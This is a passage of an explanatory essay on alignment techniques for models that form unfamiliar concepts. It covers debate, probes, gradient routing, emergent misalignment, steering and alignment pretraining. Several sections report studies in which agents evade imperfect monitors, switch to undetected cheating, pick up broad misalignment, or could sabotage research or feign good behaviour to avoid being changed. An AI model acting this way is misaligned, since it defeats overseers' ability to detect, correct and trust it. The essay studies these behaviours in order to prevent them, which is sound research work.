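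If the boundary has moved, refitting the probe can hide the change. Suppose the network has removed whales from its concept of "fish", and the old labels include cod and trout but no whales. The new probe will be as accurate as the old one on the labelled examples, so the developers will see nothing wrong. If the labels include whales as fish, the probe may combine the two new concepts to reproduce the old category, even though the network no longer uses that category.

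Each refit could also turn the probe from a translator into a simulator. As a network gets better at modelling people, "a person would call this a fish" may become easier to read from its activity than "this is a fish". A probe that at first tracked whether something is a fish could switch at the next refit to tracking whether a person would call it one, with no change in its score on the easy examples.

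## Debate over claims that use unfamiliar concepts

Debate rewards a second model, ideally a copy with the same concepts, for exposing the first model's false claims. It doesn't require reading a concept from inside the network, as probes and reporters do. But the second model still has to explain the mistake to a person, which is harder when the mistake involves a concept the person lacks.

### Narrowing a dispute to one step

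*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a zero-sum game in which two agents answer a question and take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which agent gave the most true, useful information. Both agents may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a lie. The proposal works only if lying is harder than refuting a lie.

A debate can be short because it follows only one line of argument. If Alice recommends a holiday in Alaska and Bob recommends Bali, Alice might object that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob might reply that an express service takes only two weeks. They don't need to compare the beaches or anything else about the two places. If both debaters always choose their strongest reply, the result of this exchange is evidence about how all the other lines of argument would have gone.

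The same approach works for claims that rest on a lot of data. Suppose Alice claims that 1,024 egg counts from a bay add up to 40,960, an average of 40. She must give a total for each half of the data, and the judge checks that the two totals add up to 40,960. If her overall total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong too, so Bob picks a wrong half and Alice splits it again. After ten splits, one count is left (2¹⁰ = 1,024), and the judge looks it up. The judge has done ten additions and read one record. A million counts would take only 20 additions. This works only if the judge can look up a reliable record of each count.

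Irving and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for longer debates. Let *H* be a quick procedure that the judge uses to pick a winner, with *H* = 1 if Alice wins. With perfect play, Alice wins the debate about question *q* if

∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …) = 1

In words, she has an opening statement *x*₀ and, at each later turn, a reply to whatever Bob says that leads the judge to agree with her in the end. In principle, debates like this can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. This class includes far more than the judge could solve or check alone. But the result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge applies *H* without mistakes.

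### When the judge doesn't know the words

A judge can sometimes check a step without understanding its terms. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a very long proof that comes down to a claim about "functors". If both debaters agree that the free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, and that forgetful functors and left adjoints are unique, the judge can conclude that the free functor is unique too. The proof assistant Lean checks formal proofs in much the same way. But people are less reliable than Lean, and Irving and colleagues worry that a debater could slip in a statement that looks logical but isn't.

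A debater can also introduce something unfamiliar by stating only what it does. In a proof about linear operators, for example, the debater might say that some operation stretches a certain vector by a positive factor α. The rest of the proof needs only that property. If the opponent denies that α is positive, the debate turns to how α was calculated, which might come down to

α = λ² + λ + 1 = (λ + ½)² + ¾

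Since λ is a real number, the square can't be negative, so α is at least ¾. The judge can check this with school algebra, without learning what a linear operator is.

Outside mathematics, definitions are rarely this exact. A debater who relies on a new concept has to define it, apply it to particular cases and draw conclusions from it, and the opponent can attack any of these steps.

### A haul of Q

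Suppose the fishing-boat system that sorts the catch by its own concept, Q, advises the crew to release a haul of 1,024 fish. It argues that at least 600 of them are Q, and that taking so many Q fish will reduce next year's catch. A copy of the system argues for keeping the haul, and the skipper is the judge.

The system defines a Q fish as a fish from below 40 metres with dark gills and a swollen belly. The table shows the debate that follows.

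| Point in dispute | What the skipper can check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| What "Q" means | Whether the definition is clear | Succeeds |
| Whether a typical fish is Q | Its gills, belly and depth | Succeeds |
| How many fish fit the definition | Ten additions and one fish | Succeeds |
| Whether taking Q fish reduces later catches | Records from other bays | Succeeds if the records are good |
| Whether a fish outside the definition is Q | Nothing visible to him | Stalls |
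| What happens if the boat uses a new kind of net | No records exist yet | Stalls |

The definition only approximates the system's concept. Suppose 480 of the fish fit the definition, while the system's network classifies 630 as Q. The other 150 differ from ordinary fish in hundreds of faint ways that the network has learned to combine. The opponent picks one of these 150, and the skipper sees a fish with pale gills and a flat belly. The system could add exceptions to its definition until the skipper can no longer follow it. Or it could keep the simple definition, which covers only 480 fish, and lose the debate despite having a correct argument.

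It may be better to treat a network that uses unfamiliar concepts as a measuring instrument. For example, a network might count fish of a type it calls Q, which a skipper can't recognise. If records show that bays with many Q fish usually had poor catches a year later, the skipper can still trust the count. People trust thermometers for similar reasons. But a track record is only a guide to familiar conditions, and further training could change which fish the network counts as Q.

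The system could also cheat by changing a definition partway through the debate. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) notes that a debater might define the same term differently in different subclaims. For example, the system could use "Q" for any deep-water fish when it counts the haul, and for any fish full of eggs when it discusses next year's catch. Both claims might be true, but they wouldn't support its conclusion. A skipper who rules only on the last subclaim wouldn't notice the change. One remedy is cross-examination, a form of debate that penalises debaters for inconsistent answers.

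An early experiment suggests that debate works better when a dishonest debater has to commit to a claim in advance. Irving and colleagues used a neural network as the judge of debates about handwritten digits. An honest debater and a liar could both see the whole image, but the judge saw only the six pixels they revealed. The judge was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels, 74.4% after a debate, and 88.9% after a debate in which the liar had to commit to one false digit beforehand. Similarly, debaters should probably have to fix their definition of Q before they start counting. However, the judge had already learned to recognise all ten digits, so it wasn't missing a concept.

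### Ramanujan's continued fraction

Debate is a kind of factored cognition, which means solving a hard problem by dividing it into small, mostly independent tasks. The main objection is that some expertise is intuition and can't be divided up. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, gives the example of the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who could answer some very difficult questions immediately.

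In a well-known story, a friend read Ramanujan a puzzle about a street with between 50 and 500 houses, numbered from 1. The task was to find the house for which the numbers to its left have the same sum as the numbers to its right. Ramanujan replied with a continued fraction that solved the puzzle for streets of any length. He explained that he had known the answer must be a continued fraction and had asked himself which one. It is hard to see how anyone could have split that reasoning into small tasks.

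A debate needs someone who can defend an answer, however they found it. A judge can check Ramanujan's answer, for example, without reproducing his thinking. The house is number 204 on a street of 288, and the numbers from 1 to 203 and from 205 to 288 each add up to 20,706.

Another reply is that intuition isn't a special way of thinking. Most people can't describe how they know that 5 × 8 = 40 or how they work out where to stand to catch a ball. They tend to say "intuition" only when they can't justify a result afterwards, and if they later find a proof, they cite the proof instead. This seems right, but it doesn't remove the problem. If every argument ends in mental steps that people can't inspect, a judge can only follow arguments that end in steps she can take. A chess master may see at a glance that a position is lost, but a beginner would need years of practice to learn to do that.

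The objection is stronger against amplification, a related method in which a person answers a hard question by putting smaller ones to an AI. That person has to think of the right questions, which can take most of the effort and may depend on the answers to earlier ones. In a debate, the debaters find the questions, and the human judge only has to follow the step they disagree about. In formal logic, a small, fixed set of skills is enough to check any proof.

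In other subjects, the last step may be a judgement that nobody can turn into rules. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that people routinely reason with concepts in ways they can't formalise. Buhl and colleagues give the example of research taste. A model might have learned from thousands of projects that a certain experiment isn't worth running, and a deductive argument for this could take an enormous number of steps. The 150 disputed fish raise the same difficulty.

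Debaters can sometimes avoid such judgements by looking at their consequences, as when strong programs play out a disputed chess position. This is much less useful if the consequences take ten years to appear.

### Flaws that nobody can locate

Bob could win the debate about egg counts because he could add up each half and see which total was false. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano reported debates between people in which the honest side often couldn't find the false claim in any similar way. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) describes the questions in those debates as mostly simple but counterintuitive physics problems. Dishonest debaters could make long, complicated arguments that had no short rebuttal, which Barnes and Christiano called obfuscated arguments.

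*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) uses prime numbers to illustrate the problem. A quick test can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors. Suppose *x* is the product of two enormous primes, and Alice claims that it is prime. She divides the numbers from 2 to √*x* into 1,024 ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows from the test that exactly one of these claims is false, but to find it he would have to factor *x*, and much of modern cryptography relies on how hard that is. If he guesses, he has a 1 in 1,024 chance of picking the range that contains the factor, and Alice can then split that range into another 1,024.

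Irving and colleagues suggest letting each debater see the other's internal activity, which should make deliberate lies easy to discover. This wouldn't help here, because Alice doesn't know where the factor is either. In another design, doubly-efficient debate, a debater must write out the whole argument in advance. This avoids the trick but loses the main advantage of a short debate. For example, a programmer would have to explain every part of a program in enough detail to answer any objection.

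### Asking for probabilities

Prover–estimator debate gives Bob an easier job. Alice, the prover, answers the question and splits her argument into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only has to estimate how likely each subclaim is to be true. Alice then chooses one, says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits that subclaim further. This repeats until they reach a small claim, which a person judges. Alice gains when she correctly predicts the direction of Bob's error, and gains more when the error is larger. Later rounds count for more, so that Bob can't gain by giving false estimates early and correcting them before the end.

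In the example with primes, suppose that Alice uses ten ranges. Bob can say that each of her claims has a 90% chance of being true and that exactly one is false. The chance that they are all true and *x* is prime is then zero, which agrees with the quick test. If he treated the claims as independent, that chance would be 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. Alice doesn't know which claim is false, so she will usually choose a true one, and Bob's estimate will be wrong by only 10 percentage points. If she repeats the trick in the next round, his error will be about 1 point, so she can't earn much unless she knows where the factor is.

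Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can do this in general. On average, Alice can't tell his probabilities from the truth, and he needs only moderately more computation than she does. (The bound on his computation grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in each split, so that number has to stay small.)

The drawback is that Bob can also defeat some honest arguments by making each subclaim look slightly doubtful. To rule this out, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require the honest prover's argument to be stable. Suppose that each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε. A split is ρ-stable if, for every such ε,

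*P*(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ · ε

In one example, two-thirds of the studies of a drug show that it works, and the conclusion depends on the majority. Removing that majority requires overturning a quarter of the favourable studies. If that quarter were chosen at random, each favourable study would have a 25% chance of changing, and the conclusion would certainly change. The conclusion is therefore four times as likely to change as any one favourable study, so ρ is 4. An argument that needs all ten of its steps has a ρ of 10, because if each step fails 1% of the time and no two fail together, the argument fails 10% of the time.

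With *d* rounds, developers need roughly ρ*ᵈ* debates to get a useful training signal, so a smaller ρ greatly reduces the number of debates. Suppose a claim rests on 729 observations, reached through three rounds that each split a claim into nine subclaims. If every subclaim is necessary, ρ is 9 and developers need about 9³ = 729 debates. If each conclusion needs only a majority of its subclaims, and six of the nine are true each time, ρ is 3 and about 27 debates are enough.

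### Whether a new concept would be stable

An argument about Q can be stable even if everything in it depends on one definition, because a single necessary subclaim adds only 1 to ρ. If the argument requires both a sound definition and a two-thirds majority of studies like the one in the drug example, ρ is 5. A concept that many separate observations support, such as the temperature of a gas, would probably meet the condition.

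A concept that appears in a long chain of exact inferences would do worse, since one mistake could break the chain. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest handling mathematical subclaims separately, by asking for proofs in Lean. In July 2026, they revised their paper to correct an error they had found in its definition of stability.

The method rejects a claim if no stable argument for it is available. The crew might then ignore a true warning about Q, but a false argument wouldn't become more likely to succeed. This protection assumes that the person at the bottom of the debate rules correctly, and the skipper has no good way to rule on a fish with pale gills, however stable the rest of the argument is. Buhl and colleagues also note that prover–estimator debate lacks cross-examination's protection against changing definitions. For new concepts, both problems look bigger than stability.

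### Notes that carry a concept

Another approach is to teach people the concept before asking them to use it. In imitative generalization, which Christiano proposed and Barnes described in more detail, a computer searches for written notes that help people predict data. Let *z* be the notes, *xᵢ* a situation and *yᵢ* what happened in it. The search looks for the notes with the highest

ln *P*(*z*) + Σ ln *P*(*yᵢ* | *xᵢ*, *z*)

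Here *P*(*z*) is how plausible people find the notes, and the other term measures how well people predict the data using the notes. Once the search finds good notes, people use them to judge new cases, and developers train a model to imitate those judgements so that people don't have to judge every case.

Suppose that in every training photograph the cod lie on ice and the trout lie on grass. An ordinary network might learn to recognise ice. The notes "cod are the ones on ice" and "cod have a whisker on the chin" predict these labels equally well. But people know that a fish's species doesn't depend on what it is lying on, so they give the second a much higher *P*(*z*). For Q, the notes might include a definition, photographs of borderline fish and instructions for measuring them. People could learn from these before any debate began.

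Plausibility works well as a tiebreaker, but data can outweigh it. Suppose people give a probability of 70% to what actually happened in each of 1,000 hauls when they use sensible notes, and 75% when they use strange ones. The strange notes' log score is higher by 1,000 × ln(0.75/0.70), or about 69 points. If people think the sensible notes have a one in a million chance of being right, they would have to give the strange ones a probability below about 10⁻³⁶ to reject them. With 10,000 hauls, the threshold is about 10⁻³⁰⁶, and nobody can judge plausibility that finely. The strange notes might predict better because they describe a real concept that people find odd, or because they rely on a coincidental pattern in the data that won't last.

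Useful notes might also be too long for anyone to read. Developers could then judge them by debate, with one model defending a passage and another attacking it, but these debates would have the same difficulties with definitions and hidden flaws. The notes could also be a long list of network weights with instructions for multiplying them, which might produce excellent predictions without teaching anyone anything. Gradient descent may also give a network new concepts faster than any search can turn them into readable notes. Even readable notes may leave out how the new concept relates to the question people want to answer. Christiano, Cotra and Xu raised this objection in their work on latent knowledge.

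### Experiments with hidden text

Most experiments on debate have given the debaters information the judge lacks, rather than concepts it lacks. Irving and colleagues recommended this because researchers had trouble finding AI systems that were better than people at the task. In many of the experiments, the debaters can read a story, and the judge has to answer questions about it without seeing the whole text.

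Results depend heavily on how the debate is designed. Early one- and two-turn debates between people didn't significantly improve judges' accuracy. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, judges couldn't read any of the story they were asked about, but they could question the debaters and decide when to stop. Debate worked better there than consultancy, in which one expert argues for a single answer. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters on similar questions. Debate raised accuracy from 48% to 76% for model judges and from 60% to 88% for human judges. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that training debaters to win also improved the accuracy of judges who couldn't read the story.

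A quotation from a story is convincing evidence because the judge already understands the words, but debaters have no comparable evidence for a concept the judge doesn't know. When debaters have no text that is hidden from the judge, debate doesn't consistently do better than letting the judge answer alone. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested five pairings of models on programming and logic, where a computer can check the answers. Debate beat consultancy in the three pairings where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, judges did much less checking when there was a critic. Letting the debaters rebut each other produced no measurable improvement over a single critique.

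Debate may work poorly for claims that use unfamiliar concepts. A judge who lacks the concepts may have no way to check the critic's claims, and may just summarise them and pick whichever side sounds better.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) probably comes closest to testing debate with unfamiliar concepts. Across its experiments, 507 people judged claims about topics in science and technology that few of them knew much about, such as mirror life. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated, each making three statements of up to 100 words. In the main experiment, the share of correct answers rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after the debate, but it didn't improve with consultancy.

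These percentages are consistent with 38 and then 53 correct answers from 92 judges. With two options, guessing would give about 46 correct answers, and 53 isn't clearly better. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but they give a *p*-value of 1.0, so this isn't evidence of more than chance. Groups of people with weighted votes did better, and their accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. But extra judges help less when they all lack the same concept, because they are likely to make the same mistake.

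When the researchers didn't assign model judges a starting belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could be chance. Carro and colleagues also describe two other 2026 studies that used debate in training. In one, debate training improved models' mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In the other, Kenton and colleagues found the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking compared with ordinary training on an AI's feedback.

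A better test would use a judge that actually lacks the concept. Researchers could use talkie, the language model trained on text from before 1931, and have two modern models debate what a computer program will print. The debaters would have to teach the judge what a loop is, and running the program would give the right answer. The researchers could then test the judge on new programs without debaters. If it had learned the concept, it should do well on those too.

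### Debate after release

Even if debate works during training, the model may later make claims in terms that none of those debates covered. Buhl and colleagues consider what developers would need to show before relying on debate. They sketch a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Their example is an AI agent that does research for an AI company in an isolated datacentre, and the main worry is that it will sabotage the research.

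The safety case by Buhl and colleagues requires that the agent has learned to play the debate game well, that playing it well makes the agent mostly honest, that the agent stays honest during deployment, and that its remaining errors can't add up to serious harm. They propose continuing to train the agent during deployment to keep it honest. A debate evaluates every answer or action, and developers regularly update the model using the same rewards as before. Buhl and colleagues want this because the agent will meet new situations, and because it might have behaved well in training only to avoid being changed. New concepts are a further reason to continue training, since an error rate measured on the agent's old claims may be a poor guide to its error rate on claims that use new terms.

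Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions between updates, 1% of them are bad, and sabotage requires 50 bad actions. The agent would take only about ten before each update. If it then forms a new concept and the rate rises to 6%, it would take about 60, which is enough for sabotage. Updating after every 100 actions would reduce this to about six, provided that debate catches the errors and training corrects them. But if the judge doesn't understand the new concept, the debates may reward the wrong side, and more frequent updates would only reinforce the error sooner.

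Continued training could also create the new concepts. Buhl and colleagues note that this training might make the agent more capable during deployment, so that the agent needs fewer bad actions to do serious harm. They limit their safety case to settings where a few errors are tolerable, and they don't think current techniques can support a strong version of it.

As an extra check, the company uses the agent's research papers only if they pass several separate debates. If each debate had an independent 80% chance of catching a false result, five debates would miss only 0.03% of false results. But if a paper depends on a concept that none of the judges understands, all five debates may fail for the same reason.

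*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises work on alignment safety cases for paying too little attention to safety throughout a system's life. Continued debate training partly addresses this criticism, but the written safety case may need updating too. If the agent starts describing its experiments in new terms, someone has to decide what counts as a false result in those terms before a debate can penalise one.

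## Training methods that influence which concepts form, and where

Probes, reward models and debate are mostly limited to whatever concepts a model ends up with. Developers can also intervene while the concepts are forming. Some training methods control which part of the network represents a concept, and others control whether fine-tuning relies on that concept.

### Updating only part of the network

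In ordinary training, any example can change any weight, so a concept may end up spread across the whole network. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced a way to confine it. Suppose the fishing boat's developers want whatever the learner knows about whales to sit in one small part of its network. They set that part aside and label some of the training examples that involve whales. In the simplest version, training then goes through four steps for each example:

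1. The whole network, including the whale part, makes its prediction.
2. The training algorithm works backwards through the network to find each weight's gradient, which shows how a small change to that weight would affect the error.
3. If the example has the whale label, a mask multiplies every gradient outside the whale part by zero. Otherwise, the gradients stay as they are.
4. The algorithm adjusts each weight according to its remaining gradient.

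For example, suppose a network's output is *w*₁ + *w*₂, only *w*₂ belongs to the whale part, and the correct output for whale examples is 1. The weights start at 0.2 and 0.1, so the output is 0.7 too low. If each update raises a weight by half the error, ordinary training raises the weights to 0.55 and 0.45, which gives the correct output. Deleting *w*₂ would then leave an output of 0.55, so the network would keep much of what it had learned about whales. With the mask, only *w*₂ changes. It rises towards 0.8 over several examples, and deleting it leaves an output of 0.2.

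Developers who don't want the model to have the whale concept can delete the part of the model that holds it. They can also keep that part and monitor its activity to see when the model uses the concept.

### Unlabelled data that settles in the same place

If the only aim is to remove a concept, such as whales, leaving the labelled examples out of training would be simpler. But labels are never complete, so the model would still learn about whales from unlabelled examples.

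Gradient routing works better when some labels are missing. Suppose an unlabelled whale example arrives when *w*₂ has reached 0.8. No mask applies, but the output is already correct, so there is no error and *w*₁ stays at 0.2. Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. Labelled data builds features in the chosen place, and those features also help to predict related data, so little error remains that would build the same features elsewhere.

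In one test, researchers trained a language model with 303 million parameters and confined the gradients for the word "California" to a single dimension of the activations in 13 of its 20 layers. After training, "California" was the word most closely associated with that dimension, but "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Texas" were close behind, although nobody had labelled them. This is encouraging for developers whose labels are too narrow, but it also means that deleting California might remove some of what the model knows about Oregon.

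In *Beyond Data Filtering*, from Anthropic's fellows programme, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) measured absorption more precisely. They masked the gradients of the weights directly, whereas the earlier method of Cloud and colleagues masked gradients at the outputs of a few layers, which let more information escape. They trained a 64-million-parameter model on stories in English and Spanish, and let labelled Spanish text update only a Spanish part, about 3% of each layer. In one run, they left a fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the Spanish part, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 Spanish tokens, so less than 1% of the unlabelled text had leaked into the rest of the network. Leakage stayed at or below 2% even with 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and it was lower in larger models. They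 also found from the gradients that unlabelled Spanish mostly updated the Spanish part.

They then tried to confine knowledge of biology to one part of a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. After they deleted that part, the model needed 350 steps of fine-tuning to relearn biology, compared with 50 for a model that had learned biology normally and then had it removed with a standard unlearning method. Training this way took about 5% more computation to reach the same general performance.

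Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, scaled a similar method up to 5 billion parameters, with separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a programming language. In a smaller model, they removed half the labels and measured how well the model still performed on a subject after they deleted its module. It matched an ordinary model given 60% of the training, whereas filtering out the labelled data instead produced a model that matched one given 85%. They don't know whether post-training would preserve or erode this separation. The same uncertainty applies to training that continues after release.

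### Routing instead of penalising

Penalising bad behaviour can teach a model to misbehave where nobody can detect it. Cloud and colleagues showed this with a small agent that could walk to a diamond or a ghost. Its overseers couldn't always tell which one it had reached, and the agent could see where they were watching. When it was penalised for reaching ghosts, it learned to avoid the ghosts its overseers could see and walk to nearby ones they couldn't. Cloud and colleagues then used the labelled episodes to train separate diamond and ghost modules, and ran the agent with only the diamond module. With 5% oversight, it did about as well as agents trained by other methods with six times as much oversight.

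Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, tested gradient routing on an 8-billion-parameter language model that solved arithmetic puzzles by writing programs. The model could cheat in three ways, and a monitor could detect only one of them. When they penalised attempts the monitor flagged, the model switched to another kind of cheating on about 26% of attempts. When they left the reward unchanged but let flagged attempts update only a removable module, deleting that module removed nearly all cheating. When tested on a version of the task that made cheating impossible, the model also solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than it had before training.

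The kinds of cheating that nobody had labelled never took hold during training, so the results don't show that the module absorbed them. This was probably because the model was already earning full reward from the kind that the monitor could detect. In some experiments with a much smaller model, undetected cheating did occur throughout training, and deleting the module still reduced it. However, the detected and undetected cheats in those experiments were close variants of each other. Ward and colleagues call their evidence for absorption weak, because in exploratory runs the gradients didn't separate as clearly as Shilov and colleagues had found.

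### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated questions, for example by recommending violence. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. One explanation is that a general shift towards something like an "evil character" fits the training examples more easily than learning only the narrow behaviour.

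Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, trained 12 open models on insecure code and found emergent misalignment consistently in only two, both very large. But other data can produce it in smaller models. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, found that a 7-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers to 4% of general questions after training on insecure code, but to 20% to 26% after training on bad legal, medical or security advice.

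If developers can find the direction in the network's activity that corresponds to "evil", they can stop fine-tuning from using it. Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues proposed in 2025, removes chosen directions from the activity while the model trains. For a direction *v* of length 1, this replaces the activity *h* with

*h* − (*v* · *h*) *v*

If *h* is (3, 2) and *v* is (1, 0), the result is (0, 2). Later layers no longer receive the first number, so changing it can't reduce the error, and training has to fit the examples some other way. Schreiber and Goldstein report that this reduced emergent misalignment about tenfold on the two models Casademunt and colleagues tested. The method also required a sparse dictionary for each model, and people had to work out what the dictionary's features meant.

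Stopping training early is much simpler. Schreiber and Goldstein found that, in the cases where emergent misalignment appeared, models had already learned an average of 93% of the narrow task. To stop in time, developers need a test that detects the misalignment, but they don't need a direction in the model's activations.

### Adding the direction that developers want to avoid

The persona vectors paper, also from 2025, proposed something that sounds backwards. Its preventative steering adds the "evil" direction during fine-tuning. Like other persona vectors, this direction is a difference in average activity, here between evil and helpful prompts:

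*e* = average *h* (evil) − average *h* (helpful)

During fine-tuning, researchers replace *h* with *h* + α*e*, where α sets the strength of the steering. They stop adding α*e* when training ends. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that, with this steering in place, the model doesn't need to shift in the direction of *e* to fit the data. Suppose the bad examples are easiest to fit when the "evil" activity is 5. If steering already supplies 5, training doesn't need to change the weights to produce it, and the activity falls back to about 0 once the steering stops.

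Kaczér and colleagues independently tested this method on their four kinds of bad data. It reduced emergent misalignment by 96.6% on average, but it also interfered with the narrow task. The share of bad answers to legal questions fell from 23% to 4%, even though the training was supposed to teach such answers. The "evil" direction apparently covers much of what the model needs to give bad legal advice, so blocking the general concept also kept the model from learning much of the narrow task.

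Preventative steering did worse under reinforcement learning. Ordinary training raised a small model's accuracy on school mathematics from 66% to 91%, but accuracy stayed at 66% with weak steering and dropped to 38% with strong steering. Steering the model towards "evil" presumably makes correct answers rarer, which leaves fewer to reward. Ward and colleagues had somewhat better results when they steered with a direction for cheating. This reduced cheating but didn't eliminate it, and the model solved fewer puzzles than with gradient routing.

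Kaczér and colleagues also compared these methods with a KL penalty for moving away from the original model. In one task, which gave new meanings to arithmetic symbols such as + and ×, a model solved 30% of the simplest problems after ordinary fine-tuning, 35% with preventative steering, and none with the KL penalty. The penalty worked well against emergent misalignment, but here it stopped the model from learning that familiar symbols had new meanings. This is a serious drawback for a model that has to revise its concepts.

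One recommended method is to mix in about 5% ordinary, well-behaved examples, chosen because deliberately misaligned models predict them badly. This cut emergent misalignment by 94.3% and left performance on the narrow task almost unchanged. Another method, inoculation prompting, describes the unwanted trait in the prompt during training and then removes the prompt. Developers need a word for the trait to do this, but they don't need to find a direction for it in the model's activations. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that AI companies already use inoculation prompting for leading models.

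### Text about AI in pretraining

Developers can also intervene before fine-tuning by changing the text used for pretraining. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on different mixtures of text. For two of the models, synthetic stories, articles and papers about AI systems in high-stakes situations made up about 1% of the training text. The researchers then had each model choose between an aligned and a misaligned action as an AI assistant. Some test scenarios resembled the synthetic documents, and others came from textbooks that the documents didn't cover.

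| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, similar scenarios | Misaligned choices, textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary, with most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus AI systems behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus AI systems behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Much of the difference remained after all four models went through the same post-training. Tice and colleagues then tested the models with a prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless. On the similar scenarios, the model with ordinary pretraining still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about well-behaved AI. Adding the text only in the last tenth of base training gave most of the benefit, so developers may not have to repeat all of base training.

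Surprisingly, the model trained on more text about badly behaved AI was also less misaligned after post-training than the one with ordinary pretraining. Tice and colleagues suggest that such text may make bad behaviour easier for post-training to target. If so, the result supports the concepts-first argument, because later training could penalise deception more easily in a model that already has a clear concept of it. But they measured choices between two written options and didn't examine the network's internal representations. The models may have had the same concepts but learned different expectations about what an AI assistant does.

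### When nobody has anticipated the concept

Gradient routing needs labels for some of the data, but the model doesn't need to have the concept yet. For example, developers could label examples of whales while the model still treats whales as fish, and part of the network would already be set aside for the new concept when it formed. Developers can also include relevant text in pretraining before the model forms the concept, but someone has to know what to write.

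Concept ablation and preventative steering each need a direction, so the model must already have the concept and researchers must have found its direction. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that the standard procedure can't extract directions for some traits, although a direction taken from a related fine-tuned model can work. The paper leaves open whether directions persist through fine-tuning. If a direction rotates, as the representations that earlier probes rely on can, developers who keep using the original one could remove something other than the intended concept for the rest of the training run.

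None of these methods can target the sound that stops fish from spawning, because the developers don't know about it. With gradient routing, they could label examples of harm they do know about, such as poisoned water, and hope that absorption leads the model to learn about the sound in the same part of the network. Whether this happens depends on whether the model treats the sound as similar to those examples. The sound also drives fish into the fishing net, so the model might instead learn about it along with bait and trawling, in the part that the developers intend to keep.

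Ward and colleagues mention a blog post that explores gradient routing without labels, but the method uses steering directions to set up the two modules, so someone still has to find a direction. Developers could instead look for unfamiliar concepts after training, go back to an earlier checkpoint, and train again with the unwanted one removed. They would have to recognise the concept as harmful and pay for a second run. The direction they found for it might also mean nothing at the earlier checkpoint, and the network could form the same concept along a different one.

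## Brain-like reinforcement learners that keep inventing concepts

Steven Byrnes, who doubts that a language model could learn linear algebra from a textbook in its context window, expects future AI to work more like a brain. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026), he announces a revision of his series of posts on how people could safely use an AGI that learns and thinks on the same principles as the human brain. Such an AGI would never stop forming concepts, and its goals would be made of them. Nobody has built one, and Byrnes says that nobody has invented the algorithm yet. He guesses that a superintelligent version will arrive in 5 to 25 years, or possibly sooner or later.

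### Three parts

The system has a world model, a value function and a reward function. The world model starts out empty and learns to predict what the system will observe, and all of the system's concepts come from this learning. The value function rates thoughts, a term Byrnes uses broadly to include plans, memories and imagined scenes. If the value function rates a plan highly, the system will probably carry it out. The reward function is mostly code that programmers write. It stays fixed while the other two parts learn, and it trains the value function.

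Byrnes bases this on his reading of neuroscience. In *Two subsystems*, a post in the series, he assigns more than 90% of the brain, including the cortex, to a "learning subsystem" that starts from scratch. He thinks that the hypothalamus and brainstem supply the rewards, such as the reward for eating when hungry, and that even a desire for justice comes from them indirectly. He relies partly on evidence that small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus control behaviours such as aggression and parenting. He also points out that MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, would act randomly forever if its reward were always zero.

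Researchers disagree about how much of this is right. In Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience*, a researcher who proposed in 2016 that evolution gave the brain many specialised training signals calls Byrnes's account a "remarkable synthesis". But most evolutionary psychologists, including Steven Pinker, would probably reject the idea that the cortex learns from scratch. Byrnes says people should throw out the rest of the series if his neuroscience is wrong. That seems too strict, because engineers could build a system with these three parts whether or not the brain has them.

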